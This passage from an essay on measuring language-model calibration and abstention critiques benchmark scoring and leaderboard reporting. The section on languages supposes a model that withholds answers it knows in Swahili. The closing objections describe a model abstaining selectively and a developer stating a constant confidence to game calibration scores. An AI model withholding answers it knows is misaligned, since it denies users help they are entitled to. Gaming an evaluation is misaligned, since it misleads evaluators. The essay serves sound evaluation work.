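Ravikumar's scheme needs accurate answer keys. An audit that Ravikumar cites found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. At a penalty of 9, marking one right answer wrong lowers a model's score by 10 points. Faulty keys also raise measured calibration error. A model that was always right and always certain would have a measured ECE of about 0.065 on a test with that many faulty keys.

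The proposals also apply only to questions with short, definite answers. In a long essay or a conversation, a model's confidence may vary from sentence to sentence, and Ravikumar does not settle how to score that.

### Comparing calibration at the same coverage

Models that may abstain can answer different questions, so their calibration scores on answered questions come from different samples. In the SimpleQA results that Ravikumar rescored, abstention rates ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%. Ravikumar therefore argues that calibration scores should be reported with coverage and are strictly comparable only when coverage is equal.

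A model that answers only where it is confident can look better calibrated, which is the reason Ravikumar gives, but it can also look worse. In the earlier example with three confidence values, ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.10 when the model kept only its most confident answers. Since an evaluator can't predict the direction of the effect, no simple adjustment for coverage will work.

To match model A's coverage, the evaluator would cut model B's 50 answers to 40. B's answers all have the same confidence, so the evaluator would pick 40 at random, or average over many such picks. At a coverage of 0.40, B still gets 84% right with an ECE of 0.15, while A gets 75% right with an ECE of 0. The difference in coverage therefore does not explain the contrast between the two models.

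On PopQA, Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with simply keeping GPT-5 mini's most confident answers, both at a coverage of 56.4%.

| Method | Wrong among answers | Quality of abstention | ECE on answers | Brier score on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stated confidence | 32.3% | 0.482 | 0.202 | 0.238 |
| I-CALM | 35.5% | 0.444 | 0.147 | 0.206 |

The simpler method was slightly better at choosing what to answer, while I-CALM's confidence was more accurate. Since coverage was equal, neither result comes from answering fewer questions.

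The penalty score needs no such matching. It counts every question, scoring each abstention as 0, so it can be used to compare models that answer different shares of the test.

### Checking languages and groups

A penalty for errors rewards abstention, and a model may abstain more for some people than for others. Ravikumar gives the example of medical questions in Swahili. More abstention is appropriate if the model is less accurate in that language, but not if it would answer equally hard questions in English. Ravikumar recommends publishing abstention rates and selective accuracy for each language or group, on questions of matched difficulty.

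Selective accuracy alone may not distinguish the two situations. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of medical questions in English and 50% of the same questions in Swahili, and 80% of its answers are right in each language. When forced to answer the English questions it had declined, it gets 20% of them right.

| Swahili forced answers right | Right overall, English | Right overall, Swahili | Likely explanation |
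|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 50% | The model knows less in Swahili |
| 60% | 68% | 70% | The model knows as much but withholds more |

The two rows have identical abstention rates and selective accuracy, and differ only in the forced answers. At a penalty of 1, the model in the second row should have given many of the Swahili answers it withheld. Evaluators should also split ECE by language, because overconfidence in one language and underconfidence in another can cancel in a combined figure.

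### What evaluators publish in late 2026

The largest public leaderboards tend to publish only half of this information. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives accuracy with a margin of error and, for 53 of its 55 entries, a calibration error. Every model is prompted for an answer and its confidence in that answer, but the leaderboard has no column for abstentions.

Its calibration error is a root-mean-square version, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. It can't be lower than ordinary ECE with the same bins. If half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half a gap of 0.5, ECE is 0.30 and the root-mean-square figure is 0.36, so the two aren't directly comparable.

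An accuracy ranking can leave out large differences in calibration. On the leaderboard, the second- and third-placed models have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 percentage points. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so the second-placed model's average confidence was at most about 67%. The first-placed model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. When the exam first appeared, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. Much of the improvement in calibration error since then could come from models getting more questions right while remaining about as confident as before.

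Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index takes account of abstention through AA-Omniscience, but none of the index's nine tests contributes a calibration measure. The index scores HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, only on whether the first answer is right.

Ravikumar lists the FACTS leaderboard, an ongoing comparison of models' factual accuracy, among the efforts that account for abstention, because it publishes a hedging rate beside accuracy. The hedging rate is how often a model qualifies or withholds its answers. Without a confidence score for each answer, this rate can't show whether the model was as uncertain as it should have been.

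A 2026 review by Hu and colleagues found no major model release since GPT-4 in which the developer explicitly evaluated calibration.

Research papers come closer to a full report.

| Source | Abstention | Calibration | Forced answers after abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | No | Root-mean-square error | No |
| Artificial Analysis, AA-Omniscience | Yes | No | No |
| *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* | Yes, combined with hedging | ECE on plain answers, with their number | No |
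| Al Nazi and colleagues | Yes | ECE, by source of confidence | No |
| Zong and colleagues | Yes | ECE and Brier score, on answered and on all questions | Yes |

Al Nazi and colleagues replaced the video, sound or text in each example with unrelated material, so that the evidence conflicted, and had people judge when abstaining was right. They found that asking the models to reason step by step brought most models' abstention rates closer to the human judgments but also made the models more overconfident. A reader who saw only one of these results would recommend for or against step-by-step reasoning depending on which one it was.

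Their measure of abstention, "abstention calibration error", also has a misleading name. It compares how often models and people abstain at each level of conflict, without using confidence values. If people judged that 4% of the examples at one level called for abstention, a model that abstained on a completely different 4% would have no error at that level.

### Objections

Leaderboards need a single ranking, which the penalty score provides once the organisers choose a penalty. They should choose it before seeing the results, publish the ranking at other penalties too, and show the calibration figures alongside. If readers will act on stated confidence, organisers could instead rank by Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Alignment Score, which users can weight towards the thresholds that matter to them. Rankings can also allow ties. Scale Labs sets a model's rank at 1 plus the number of models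 that are better than it by more than their margins of error, so the second to sixth entries on its list share second place.

Stated confidence and abstention both vary with the prompt, as Moon's experiments with one added line showed for abstention. An evaluator who accepts abstention rates despite this has little reason to exclude confidence on the grounds that publishing it gives a false impression of precision. Evaluators can address the variation in both by choosing several wordings in advance, using them for every model, and publishing the range of results. If they instead chose the best wording for each model after seeing the scores, the results would reflect the search for a good wording as much as the model.

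A second pass also costs money, but less than running the whole test again, because only the abstentions need forced answers: 60 questions for A and 50 for B. On a large benchmark, a random sample of the abstentions is enough. If a model abstains on 1,200 of 3,000 questions, forcing answers to a random 400 of those 1,200 gives the share it would have got right to within about five percentage points.

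The last objection is that a developer can make ECE look good by having the model state the same confidence every time. This would be visible in the other figures. If A stated 0.42 every time, its AUROC would fall to 0.5 and its Brier score would worsen to the 0.244 listed for constant confidence. A developer could also lower ECE by correcting the confidence values with the test's own answer key, so evaluators should require that any correction use other questions. If a model abstains wherever its confidence is wrong, ECE on the answered questions will look good, but coverage will fall and the error will be visible in the forced answers.
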